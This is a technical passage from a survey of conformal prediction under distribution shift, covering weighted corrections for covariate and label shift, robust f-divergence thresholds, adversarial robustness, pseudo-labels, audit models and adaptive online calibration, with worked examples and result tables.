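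Standard tests for distribution shift did not separate the failures from the successes. In one test, a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones was more than 99.9% accurate on every task, including the sales office. The rank correlation between the tests' results and the drop in coverage was at most 0.19. This agrees with the theoretical argument that the effect of a change in the inputs on coverage cannot be determined from the change alone.

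Lee proposes a different warning sign, the most important feature's share of total feature importance, which users can calculate before deployment. Its rank correlation with the drop in coverage was 0.83 across the eight tasks and 0.85 when Lee added eight tasks from other fields. The evidence is still thin. Lee compared five measures of concentration on the original tasks, and only this one was clearly associated with the drop. It also worked poorly for random forests, with a correlation of 0.30, and would have raised a false alarm for the sales office, where the top feature accounted for 43% of the importance.

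The passage of time alone was much less harmful. When Lee repeated the experiment with models trained on 2018 data and tested on the second half of 2019, the losses were between 6 and 143 times smaller.

### Problems specific to LAC

Lee's results show that APS can fail as badly as LAC. Both methods compute a threshold once from old scores, and both lose coverage when the true label's score moves past it. On MMLU-Pro, where Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested APS, thresholds from other settings reduced its average coverage by 24 points, from 0.97 to 0.73, compared with a loss of 26 points for LAC. The penalty in RAPS had no consistent effect in Lee's study. In a separate comparison with APS, it reduced the drop for the sales group from 73.5 points to 10.4 but increased the drop for shipping condition from 60.4 to 67.8.

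LAC can also lose coverage when new labels are added, because it compares each label's own probability with a fixed number. Sharma and Dutta calibrated vision-language models on 250 classes, then added 750 more to the list of possible answers while still using images from the original classes. LAC's coverage fell from 90% to between 78% and 80%, while APS lost at most 3.7 points in these tests.

The probabilities sum to one, so adding labels lowers the probabilities of the others. Suppose the true label has a probability of 0.30, a more likely label has 0.60 and LAC's threshold is 0.25. If the added labels receive a fifth of the total probability, the true label's probability falls to 0.24 and LAC excludes it. If none of the added labels ranks above the true label, its APS score, the summed probability down to its rank, falls from 0.90 to 0.72, which puts it even further inside the APS cut-off.

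APS depends on scores that behave like probabilities. SigLIP normally scores each class separately, and its scores do not sum to one. With raw scores, the average APS set on ImageNet-Sketch contained 940 of the 1,000 labels, while the average LAC set contained two. Sharma and Dutta therefore converted the scores to ordinary probabilities before comparing SigLIP with the other models.

A shift towards easier cases can also raise coverage above its target. When Sharma and Dutta reversed their experiment and calibrated APS on the drawings, it covered 93% of the ordinary photographs. Thresholds from harder images were safe for easier ones here, but Sharma and Dutta say this is not a general rule for choosing calibration data.

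## Corrections that assume a particular kind of shift

A user without labels from the new distribution can still correct the threshold if they know something about how the data changed. The user cannot confirm that coverage is on target from unlabelled inputs alone, so each correction below also needs an assumption that limits the possible changes, such as that only the inputs changed, that only the class frequencies changed, or that the change is small. If the assumption is false, coverage can miss the target without any visible sign.

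### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. The calibration labels are therefore still representative for their inputs, but the inputs appear in the wrong proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects the proportions by weighting each calibration case by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where q is the input density under the new distribution and p is the density under the old one.

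Let Sᵢ be the true-class score of calibration case i. For a new input x, the threshold t̂(x) is the highest calibration score t for which

[w(x) + sum of w(Xᵢ) over cases with Sᵢ < t] / [w(x) + sum of w(Xᵢ) over all n cases] ≤ α.

If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary threshold, the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest score. If no score meets the condition, the classifier returns every label.

The proof changes only the third step of the rank argument:

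1. Suppose we see all n + 1 labelled cases but do not know which one is new.
2. If case i is the new one, its input came from the new distribution and the others came from the old one. This arrangement is w(Xᵢ) times as likely as it would be if all n + 1 cases were old.
3. Case i is therefore the new one with probability w(Xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. With equal weights, this is 1/(n + 1).
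4. The set misses the true label only if the new case is among the lowest-scoring cases that together carry at most a share α of the total weight. The probability of an error is therefore at most α.

The weight w(x) in the numerator replaces the "+ 1" of the ordinary procedure. The new case's true-class score is unknown, so the formula treats it as the lowest. This matters when the new input was rare in the old data. With 1,000 calibration cases whose weights sum to 1,000 and α = 0.1, any input with a weight above 111 receives every label.

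In the example with three inputs, suppose only input 3 occurs from now on and the coverage target is 85%. The old threshold of 0.30 gives the set {a, b}, which covers 75%. Inputs 1 and 2 now have weight 0, and input 3 has weight 3. Among 300 calibration cases, about 100 have input 3, and about 25 of these have the true label c, with a score of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.30, the new case and the calibration cases with lower scores together have (25 × 3 + 3) / 303, or 26%, of the weight, which exceeds the permitted 15%. At 0.25, only the new case counts, with 1% of the weight. The threshold therefore drops to 0.25, and the set becomes {a, b, c}. Coverage rises to 100% because no set of two labels reaches 85% for this input.

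Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on numerical predictions, using NASA measurements of the noise levels of 1,503 aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage averaged 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights.

With weights, coverage varied more between runs than it does without a shift, because the threshold depends mainly on the few cases with large weights. A common formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 100 for the 300 cases above. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only as many calibration cases as the effective sample size, coverage varied about as much as it had with weights.

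The 1 − α guarantee is an average over calibration samples, as in the ordinary method. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the coverage obtained from a single calibration sample. In one of its examples, a small group of inputs becomes about 21 times as likely and the others become slightly less likely. A bound that scales with the largest weight divides the calibration set's size by about 21, but the effective sample size given by the formula above falls by less than a quarter.

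### Estimated weights and poor overlap

The density ratio is usually unknown, so the user estimates it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of being new, the odds p̂/(1 − p̂) can serve as the input's weight, because they are proportional to the density ratio and constant factors cancel in the threshold formula. On the wing data, weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave an average coverage of 91.0%. These data had only five features, and the logistic regression had exactly the right form for the shift.

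With estimated weights, the theorem guarantees coverage for the distribution they imply, which may differ from the true new distribution. By the same argument as for the earlier total variation bound, coverage on the true new distribution can fall below 1 − α by up to the total variation distance between the two input distributions. This distance is hard to check and can be large for images or text.

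Poor overlap between old and new inputs is a problem even when the weights are exact. In Lee's supply-chain records, a classifier could tell old inputs from new ones with more than 99.9% accuracy. Odds that extreme give most old cases almost no weight and most new inputs an enormous weight, so the weighted method would return every label for most new inputs. If some new inputs are impossible under the old distribution, their weights are infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Tibshirani and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when their random forests gave about 2% of inputs a probability of exactly 1 of being new. They limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which keeps the sets finite but makes the weights less accurate.

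Weighting by inputs also has no effect under a pure concept shift. When a and c swap probabilities for input 3, the input frequencies stay the same, so every weight is 1 and coverage stays at 0.80.

### Label shift

For label shift, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, weight each calibration case by w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the new frequency of its class divided by the old one. The new case's weight depends on its unknown label, so the classifier tests each candidate label y with the weight w(y), and the threshold may differ slightly between labels. If the class frequencies are known, coverage is again at least 1 − α for any sample size.

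Suppose the three classes in the running example become equally frequent. The weights are then 0.53 for a, 1.37 for b and 2.70 for c. With many calibration cases and an 85% target, applying these weights lowers the threshold from 0.30 to 0.25. Coverage rises from 0.63 to 0.86, and ambiguity from 1.79 to 2.24.

The correction changes the threshold but not the order in which labels enter the sets, which still reflects the label distribution before the shift. A user who knows the weights can also update the probabilities by multiplying each p̂(y|x) by w(y) and rescaling the results to sum to one. In the example, calibrating on the updated probabilities gives coverage of 0.88 with ambiguity of only 2.12.

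Estimating class frequencies is easier than estimating a density ratio for images, because it requires only K numbers. Podkopaev and Ramdas use black-box shift estimation, which compares the classifier's guesses on new inputs with its known error rates. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones as sick, and it labels 34% of new patients as sick. If q is the new share of sick patients, then 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34, so q is 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove coverage with estimated frequencies only in the limit of large samples. In their experiments on simulated data and wine ratings, estimated weights did nearly as well as true ones, and the uncorrected sets fell well short of the target coverage.

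Separate thresholds for each class make these estimates unnecessary. Label shift doesn't change the distribution of scores within each class, so the guarantee for each class still holds exactly in finite samples, and total coverage also stays at its target. In the running example, the class thresholds of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 cover at least 89% of every class, whatever the class frequencies.

Class-specific thresholds give larger sets. When the classes are equally frequent, these thresholds have an ambiguity of 2.58, compared with 2.24 for the weighted threshold. They also require enough calibration cases from each class. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect the weighted method to give more informative sets because it protects against only one particular label shift, whereas class-specific thresholds protect against all label shifts.

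Assuming the wrong kind of shift can leave coverage too low. Suppose again that the classes become equally frequent, but the target is 90% and the old threshold is 0.25. A user who assumes a covariate shift reweights the inputs, calculates a coverage of 95% and leaves the threshold alone, but true coverage is 86%. The label-shift correction lowers the threshold to 0.10, which raises true coverage to 95%.

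Neither label-shift method works if the inputs within a class change. For example, German 7s look different from American ones. In Sharma and Dutta's experiments, class thresholds set on photographs left some classes of drawings with almost no coverage. In principle, the weights q(x, y)/p(x, y) correct any shift, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove coverage for them by the same argument. But a user can rarely estimate this ratio unless it depends only on x or only on y.

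### A limit on the size of the shift

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the shift is limited in size but allows any part of the distribution to change. It measures the size with an f-divergence, the average of a convex function f of the ratio between new and old probabilities. With f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the divergence is half the average squared difference between that ratio and 1. The user chooses a radius ρ and wants coverage of at least 1 − α under every distribution whose divergence from the old one is at most ρ.

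The worst-case threshold turns out to be an ordinary threshold for a stricter target. If the sets have coverage β on the old data, the lowest coverage that a shift of size ρ can cause is

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. (The paper gives this formula for f(t) = (t − 1)², but it matches the version with the factor ½.) The user therefore solves g(β) = 1 − α and calibrates for coverage β. For a 90% target, this gives:

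| Radius ρ | Worst coverage without correction | Coverage to aim for on old data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.8% | 93.5% |
| 0.05 | 80.5% | 96.1% |
| 0.1 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 99.5% |

With n calibration cases, coverage is at least 1 − α minus a term of order 1/n, and a small change to α removes that term. If the true shift is larger than the user allowed for, the guarantee weakens gradually. For example, if the user allows for a divergence of ρ = 0.05 and the true divergence is 0.1, coverage is still at least about 87%.

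The method is cautious because it protects against shifts in every direction. When only input 3 occurs in the running example, the divergence is exactly 1. For an 85% target, a user who knows only this number has to aim for 99% coverage on the old data, which requires a threshold of 0.08. A user who knows that the shift affects only the inputs can use 0.25. The first user needs the lower threshold because a radius of 1 also allows changes in the label probabilities, which could reduce coverage to 58% at a threshold of 0.25.

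Choosing ρ is the hardest part. Cauchois and colleagues suggest using differences within the old data as a guide to future ones. They look for regions of inputs that have low coverage and contain at least a chosen share of the calibration cases. To find them, they either sample random directions in the input space or use a regression to find the direction in which the classifier does worst. They then set the threshold so that coverage reaches the target within the worst regions found, and calculate the corresponding ρ from the formula. In the running example, the worst region with a third of the cases is input 3 alone, which gives a threshold of 0.25 and a ρ of about 0.06.

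The theorem holds for any ρ that is large enough, but the rule for choosing ρ is a heuristic, as they acknowledge. Future data may differ from the old data by more than the old data differ among themselves. For example, a post office that has only American envelopes can't learn from them how much German handwriting will lower coverage.

### Adversarial inputs

An attacker may alter individual inputs to make the classifier fail, for example by adding faint noise to an image. Corrections for such attacks usually assume that no input can change by more than some distance ε. If a change of this size can lower any label's estimated probability by at most M, the corrected threshold is t̂ − M. A true label whose estimated probability was at least t̂ before the attack still has a probability of at least t̂ − M after it, so coverage remains at least 1 − α. Gendler and colleagues introduced this approach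 to conformal prediction in 2022.

In the earlier calibration example, the threshold was 0.21 and a digit had estimates of 0.55 for 4, 0.35 for 9 and 0.10 for 7. If M is 0.12, the threshold drops to 0.09 and the set also includes 7. If M is 0.21 or more, the classifier returns all ten digits.

Ordinary neural networks rarely have a useful M, because small changes to an image can alter their probabilities almost completely. Gendler and colleagues therefore used randomised smoothing, which averages a score over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. An attack of size ε then moves the normal quantile of this average by at most ε/σ. A smoothed threshold of 0.21 therefore drops to 0.096 when ε/σ is 0.5 and to 0.035 when it is 1. More noise reduces the drop but makes the image harder to classify. The average is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies,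 so a strict guarantee must also allow for sampling error.

Noisy copies of an attacked image have a distribution close to that of noisy copies of the original. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses this to connect adversarial robustness with the worst-case threshold of Cauchois and colleagues. For most choices of f, a bound obtained through an f-divergence is looser than one calculated directly, so it gives larger sets, though it may be easier to compute.

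*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* applies the same idea to a whole distribution. If each class's inputs move by at most ρ and a move of one unit changes any score by at most L, every score changes by at most Lρ. If the threshold is not corrected, coverage then falls by at most Lρ times the maximum density of the score.

In the earlier example of the faulty instrument, with its 90% target, this kind of protection increases ambiguity. Each unit of movement changes the log odds by 2, so to allow for movements of up to 1 in either direction, the user lowers the threshold from 0.363 to 0.072. Both classes are then guaranteed at least 90% coverage, even if an attacker chooses the movement separately for each reading, but only if no reading moves by more than 1. The classifier now returns both labels for readings between −1.28 and 1.28, compared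 with −0.28 and 0.28 before. If no reading moves, ambiguity is 1.60 instead of 1.14.

### Unknown mixtures of known groups

New data may contain the same groups as the old data in different proportions. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) assume that the group, or domain, of each calibration case is known, and train a second classifier to estimate the domain of each new input. They then set the threshold so that coverage reaches the target for the estimated mixture of domains.

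For example, suppose a threshold of 0.20 covers 95% of American digits and 75% of German ones, while 0.15 covers 96% and 82%. If 60% of the new envelopes are American, these thresholds cover 87% and just over 90% overall, so the user needs 0.15 for a 90% target. A worst-case method would need a threshold low enough for a batch that is entirely German.

Wang et al. prove coverage for two versions. The first sets a new threshold for each input and requires a domain classifier that is either the best possible or multicalibrated. Multicalibrated means that, in every possible test mixture, the classifier's estimates are right on average among inputs with the same estimate. The second sets one threshold for a batch of new inputs and requires only that the average estimate be right in every test mixture. Both need labelled cases from every domain that will occur, because a domain classifier trained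 on American and German envelopes, for example, has to treat Swiss ones as American or German.

A third version works without known domains. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new input in a network's internal representation and discards the least similar ones. Wang and colleagues support it only with experiments.

### Weighting for language models

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts weighted conformal prediction to text. Estimating density ratios for raw prompts is infeasible, so the method first converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. It then trains a classifier to distinguish old prompts from a batch of new ones and computes the weights from the classifier's odds.

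Even in this smaller space, a new prompt can have a much larger weight than any calibration prompt, in which case the classifier returns every answer. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the new prompt's own weight with the largest calibration weight. This gives one threshold for the whole batch and makes it less likely that the sets contain every answer.

The change also gives up the exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a weighted average of total variation distances, a bound similar to that of Barber and colleagues. The user can't calculate these distances without new labels. They are small if prompts with similar meanings have similar score distributions, which is an assumption about both the language model and the representation.

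Experiments on the method used the LAC score and multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. Each calibrated on one subject and tested on another, giving 272 ordered pairs of subjects for each of 16 open language models. Without correction, median coverage was below the 90% target for several models. Weighting raised the median for every model but made the prediction sets modestly larger. It helped most where uncorrected coverage was furthest below the target. Coverage below 90% became less common with weighting but still occurred.

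### Corrections based on the scores of unlabelled inputs

Other methods use the classifier's scores on new inputs to estimate how far the threshold should move, without modeling how the inputs changed.

Correia and Louizos use their label-free bound on the coverage gap, averaged over all error levels, to reweight the calibration cases. For each new input, the bound uses the lowest and highest scores of any label. Computing it is an optimal transport problem, because it depends on how far the scores would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Correia and Louizos choose the weights that minimize the bound, then take the threshold from the weighted scores.

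A second version replaces the two extremes with the score of a randomly chosen label and the score of a label drawn from the classifier's own probabilities. The true scores usually lie between these two distributions, but they don't have to. The corrected threshold is a heuristic in both versions, because a small bound on the average gap does not prove that coverage reaches 90% at the user's error level.

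Kasa and others proposed a simpler heuristic, which divides the threshold by a high quantile of the entropy of the predictions on the new inputs. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability across the labels. A prediction spread evenly over 20 labels has an entropy of 3.0, and if the quantile is also 3.0, a threshold of 0.21 falls to 0.07.

Correia and Louizos compared these methods at a 90% coverage target, mostly with 300 labelled old images and 300 unlabelled new ones. iWildCam contains animal photographs taken by automatic cameras, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted ImageNet images. Each cell shows coverage and the average number of labels in the prediction set.

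| Correction | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, level 1 | ImageNet-C, level 3 | ImageNet-C, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6%; 24 | 78.7%; 2.7 | 58.7%; 3.3 | 29.8%; 3.3 |
| Estimated density ratios | 80.3%; 26 | 84.0%; 5.3 | 71.7%; 13 | 48.2%; 29 |
| Entropy | 95.2%; 80 | 96.6%; 42 | 93.7%; 119 | 86.1%; 282 |
| Optimal transport, all labels | 85.2%; 38 | 92.7%; 18 | 89.4%; 72 | 74.7%; 151 |
| Optimal transport, sampled labels | 88.2%; 46 | 94.8%; 29 | 93.5%; 123 | 84.0%; 266 |
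| Threshold from labelled new images | 90.0%; 52 | 89.8%; 11 | 89.9%; 80 | 89.7%; 339 |

Estimated density ratios recovered only part of the lost coverage. The other methods came closer to the target but often overshot it. At the mildest corruption level, the entropy method returned about four times as many labels as necessary. At the strongest level, reaching 90% coverage required sets of 339 of the 1,000 labels, even with a threshold computed from labelled new images, so correcting the threshold alone could not have produced useful sets at that coverage.

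When Correia and Louizos also changed the class frequencies, the entropy method's coverage on ImageNet-C dropped to 79%, 60% and 31%, about the same as without correction. The optimal-transport results hardly changed. The entropy method's drop is surprisingly large, since different class frequencies should not make corrupted images much easier for the network, so details of the test may have contributed. Correia and Louizos warn that their method can do worse than no correction when there is little or no shift.

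### Pseudo-labels

Another option is to calibrate on the new inputs, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. Sharma and Dutta found that this lowered coverage on drawings, and *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* explains why. The paper scores each label by the margin between its raw score and the highest raw score among the other labels. The predicted label always has the largest margin, so calibrating on predicted labels makes the threshold too strict. At an 80% target, the classifier returns only its predicted label for about 80% of inputs and an empty set for the rest, however severe the shift. Coverage therefore can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

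The paper proves that coverage after the shift is at least 1 − α minus two terms. The first is the classifier's loss on data from before the shift, which counts wrong answers fully and correct answers with a small margin partly. The second is Lρ, the most the margin can change when each class's inputs move by at most ρ. If the loss is 0.10 and Lρ is 0.15, the bound guarantees only 55% coverage for an 80% target. The bound also assumes that class frequencies stay the same.

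The proposed remedy keeps the guess where the classifier is confident and replaces it with a random label where the entropy is high. Random labels usually have low margins, so the threshold becomes looser. The user chooses the entropy cut-off so that the same procedure reaches the target on labelled old data. Coverage is provably never lower than with guesses alone, but it is not guaranteed to reach the target on new data. The table gives coverage and average set size under the strongest shifts the paper reports, at an 80% target. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

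| Source of the threshold | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled old images | 23.9%; 0.4 | 30.0%; 0.8 | 56.0%; 5.0 |
| Guesses | 33.4%; 0.8 | 29.1%; 0.8 | 26.4%; 0.8 |
| Guesses and random labels | 52.5%; 2.3 | 78.4%; 4.8 | 86.1%; 24.6 |
| Entropy method | 61.7%; 3.1 | 38.6%; 1.2 | 84.2%; 20.5 |
| Labelled new images | 80.3%; 5.5 | 80.0%; 5.1 | 79.7%; 17.1 |

Random labels nearly restored coverage on CIFAR-10 but fell far short on MNIST. Under a mild shift on CIFAR-100, they overshot, giving 93% coverage with 15 labels, when six labels were enough for 80% coverage.

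The entropy method and the random-label method loosen the threshold only if the classifier becomes less certain on new inputs. When the faulty instrument shifts readings left by 2, the classifier becomes more certain and the entropy falls, so neither method loosens the threshold. Calibrating on the guesses would give at most 58% coverage, the classifier's accuracy, which is even lower than the 62% from the old threshold.

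## Corrections that use labels from the new distribution

With labels from the new distribution, a user can restore total coverage without knowing how the data changed. The simplest method is to label a random sample of new cases and use them to recalibrate the old classifier without retraining it. The rank argument still applies, so coverage is at least 1 − α for later cases that are exchangeable with the new sample.

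The labeled sample must be random. If clerks label only the legible envelopes, the calibration cases are easier than later ones and the threshold is too high. The guarantee also no longer holds if the distribution changes again.

### Recalibration with few labels

The number of new labels limits what recalibration can do. As with any calibration sample, prediction sets with a 90% coverage target cannot exclude any class until there are at least nine labels.

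With nine labels, coverage still varies widely from one sample to another. Even with 50 labels, the Beta distribution puts coverage below 85% for about 11% of samples. Adding 1,000 old cases to the 50 new ones would make the threshold more stable, but also bring it close to the old threshold, which is wrong for the new distribution.

Recalibration also leaves the classifier as it was. In the example with the faulty instrument, suppose the readings move left by 2. The boundary between the classes moves from 0 to −2, but the classifier still places it at 0. With many new labels and a 90% target, the results are:

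| | Coverage, left class | Coverage, right class | Total coverage | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold (0.363) | over 99.9% | 24% | 62% | 1.07 |
| Recalibrated threshold (0.025) | over 99.9% | 80% | 90% | 1.46 |
| Classifier corrected for the fault | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.14 |

Recalibration restores total coverage by returning both labels for nearly half the readings, whereas a corrected classifier would return both for only 14%. The recalibrated sets also cover the two classes unequally, because changing the threshold can only widen the region that gets both labels and can't move it to the new boundary.

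### Finding where the old classifier fails

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use some of the new labels to learn where the old classifier is unreliable. Their method trains a second model, the audit model, on half of the new labelled cases to predict whether the old classifier's top label is right, and keeps the other half for calibration. The audit model can use the input, the old classifier's confidence and the distance to the old training data. Its output r̂(x) is the estimated probability that the old classifier is right about x.

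The audit model can be used in the prediction sets in two ways. One is to replace the old label probabilities. The old top label gets r̂(x), and the other labels share the remaining 1 − r̂(x), for example in proportion to past mistakes. Suppose the classifier reads a digit as 4 and r̂(x) is 0.6. If three quarters of its wrong 4s among the new cases were 9s and the rest were 7s, the new probabilities are 0.6 for 4, 0.3 for 9 and 0.1 for 7. Calibrating on these probabilities guarantees total coverage even if the audit model is poor.

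The other way keeps the old probabilities but calibrates within groups of inputs with similar r̂(x). The simplest version sets one threshold for inputs with r̂(x) up to 0.7 and another for the rest. A stricter version uses five cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives overlapping groups. Coverage is then at least 1 − α in every group.

This guarantee applies to the groups that the audit model defines, which may not match the inputs on which the classifier is truly unreliable. Zhou and colleagues bound how much coverage can differ as a result. If 10% of inputs are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs on the wrong side of the cut-off, the lower bound on coverage for the truly unreliable inputs is only 68% at a 90% target.

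They tested the method on CIFAR-10, with a new distribution in which 10% of the photographs had severely altered contrast. The table shows results with 2,000 new labels. An image counts as "unreliable" if the old classifier was right about at most a third of the 50 most similar images in a separate sample.

| Method | Total coverage | Average labels | Coverage, unreliable images | Average labels, unreliable images |
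|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration only | 90.0% | 1.9 | 45.8% | 3.5 |
| Retrained classifier | 90.0% | 5.6 | 81.0% | 6.7 |
| Audit, new probabilities | 90.0% | 3.5 | 88.8% | 8.3 |
| Audit, two groups | 90.2% | 2.7 | 70.4% | 6.2 |
| Audit, overlapping groups | 90.1% | 2.7 | 80.3% | 7.3 |

Every method met the target for total coverage, but recalibration alone left the true label out of the sets for more than half of the unreliable images. The best version of the audit nearly doubled coverage on those images by returning about eight of the ten labels for them. A user can learn little from such a large set except that the image needs a closer look.

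The audit worked better on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images classified as tumour or normal. A tenth of the new images came from a hospital absent from the training data. With 2,000 labels, the new probabilities raised coverage of unreliable images from 24% to 90%, while the average prediction set stayed at about 1.03 labels. Images that the classifier usually gets wrong are easy to handle when there are only two classes, because the other label is usually right.

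These comparisons favour the audit in some respects. Zhou and colleagues retrained the classifier from scratch on half of the new labels, which was at most 1,000 images in these tests. Fine-tuning the old network would probably work better. Even the retrained classifier covered 91% of the unreliable images on Camelyon17, with 1.13 labels on average. The audit's advantage over plain recalibration also shrinks as shifted cases become more common. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 images had altered contrast, recalibration with 500 labels covered 77% of the unreliable ones. All the experiments used APS scores, so the set sizes may differ for LAC.

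### How many labels class-specific sets need

A user who wants 90% coverage in every class needs more labels. Han and colleagues proved that, without an assumption about the shift, old labels and unlabelled new inputs are not enough to determine the right threshold for each class.

Han and colleagues propose collecting labelled cases of each class from the new distribution and setting a conservative threshold for each class. Ordinary class thresholds guarantee coverage on average over calibration samples. Han and colleagues want a guarantee for the particular sample used, with a probability of at most δ that coverage falls below its target in any of the K classes. They therefore allow each class a failure probability of δ/(2K).

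This sets a minimum number of labels. The loosest threshold that m cases of a class can support is their lowest true-class score. Its coverage is below 1 − α if all m scores lie above the α quantile, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. The threshold is therefore usable only if

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ/(2K).

With fewer labels, the method includes that class in every set. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum grows slowly with the number of classes, but the total grows quickly:

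| Classes | Labels per class | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 570 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

To bring every threshold within ε of its correct value, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to (log K)/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case. The log K factor arises because all K thresholds must be accurate at once, so the chance of failure for each has to shrink as K grows.

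Rare classes further increase the number of labels needed when the user labels cases as they arrive. In a simulation with 345 classes, each needing at least 91 labels for a usable threshold, the most common classes were ten times as frequent as the rarest. After 31,395 labels, an average of 91 per class, 59% of the classes still had too few.

Using the old class thresholds requires no new labels, but the effect depends on the shift. Han and colleagues compared a common old threshold for all classes with a separate old threshold for each class on several new datasets. In each cell below, the figure for the common threshold comes first.

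| Shift | Total coverage | Worst class | Average labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people (60 classes) | 88%; 88% | 70%; 77% | 3.9; 4.7 |
| Clip art to photographs (65 classes) | 98%; 97% | 19%; 86% | 1.6; 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs (345 classes) | 97%; 95% | 46%; 62% | 4.9; 13.9 |
| Human actions, another dataset (5 classes) | 50%; 49% | 0%; 0.1% | 0.7; 0.8 |

Separate thresholds substantially improved coverage for the worst class in the clip-art test but had no effect in the last test. On the sketches, they improved coverage for the worst class, but average coverage across the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%.

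A small number of new labels can also be worse than none. In the test with new people, the old class thresholds gave the weakest tenth of classes an average coverage of 79%, with 4.6 labels per set. Ordinary class thresholds computed from 19 new labels per class gave 76%, with 7.0 labels per set. They did better than the old thresholds only at about 42 new labels per class, or 2,520 in total. Even with more than the minimum number of labels they need, the cautious thresholds produced much larger sets than the ordinary ones, 4.4 times as large at 79 new labels per class and 2.25 times as large at 149.

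### Labels that arrive over time

Sometimes the true label becomes known soon after each prediction, for instance when a clerk checks every envelope. The user can then adjust the threshold continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level α with a level α_t that changes after every case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

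Here err_t is 1 if the set for case t missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The threshold for case t is the α_t quantile of the stored true-class scores. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A correct set raises it by 0.0005, so nine correct sets cancel one error.

The long-run error rate approaches α whatever the data, for the following reasons:

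1. If α_t falls below 0, the classifier returns every label. It can't make an error, so the level rises.
2. If α_t exceeds 1, the classifier returns an empty set. It makes an error, so the level falls.
3. A single step is smaller than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
4. Adding up the first T updates gives α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of errors).

Rearranging the last line gives

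|errors/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. The bound is this large only because it also covers error rates that are too low. Since the level can't fall below −0.005, the number of errors exceeds 10% of the cases by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21. After 1,000 cases, the error rate is therefore at most 12.1%. The proof uses no probability, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses every case.

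The guarantee covers only the average error rate over time, so it permits long runs of errors. Suppose the first 800 cases are easy and every set is correct. The level rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the sets become small. If the data then change abruptly, the classifier can make 112 errors in a row before the level falls below zero. The error rate over all 912 cases is still only 12.3%. A rule that ignored the inputs and repeatedly returned every label nine times and then an empty set would also satisfy the guarantee.

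A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the sets less stable. With γ = 0.05, three errors in a row lower the level from 0.1 to below zero, and the classifier then returns every label for the next case. Gibbs and Candès show that, under a simplified model, the best step size grows with the square root of the typical change in the correct level, which users rarely know in advance.

The method also depends on the stored scores. If they all come from before the fault, and the faulty instrument moves readings left by 2, the level that restores 90% coverage is about 0.002. With γ = 0.005 and no random variation, coverage rises from 62% to only 76% over about the first 70 cases. Later, a single error pushes the level below zero, so the classifier alternates between giving both labels for every reading and giving sets that are too small. Replacing old scores with recent ones avoids such extreme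 levels.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on numerical predictions. For stock-market volatility, they used scores from the latest 1,250 trading days, and coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90%. A fixed level failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They showed results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12. They also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with counties ordered from east to west. Coverage with a fixed level dropped where the time zone changed, while the adaptive method stayed close to 90%.

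Later work aims for faster adaptation. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for short periods without requiring the user to know the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past predictions as new data arrive but leaves the update of α_t unchanged, so the long-run guarantee still holds. The original method needs a label after every case, and Gibbs and Candès left delayed labels and large batches of labels as open problems.

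### Monitoring for lost exchangeability

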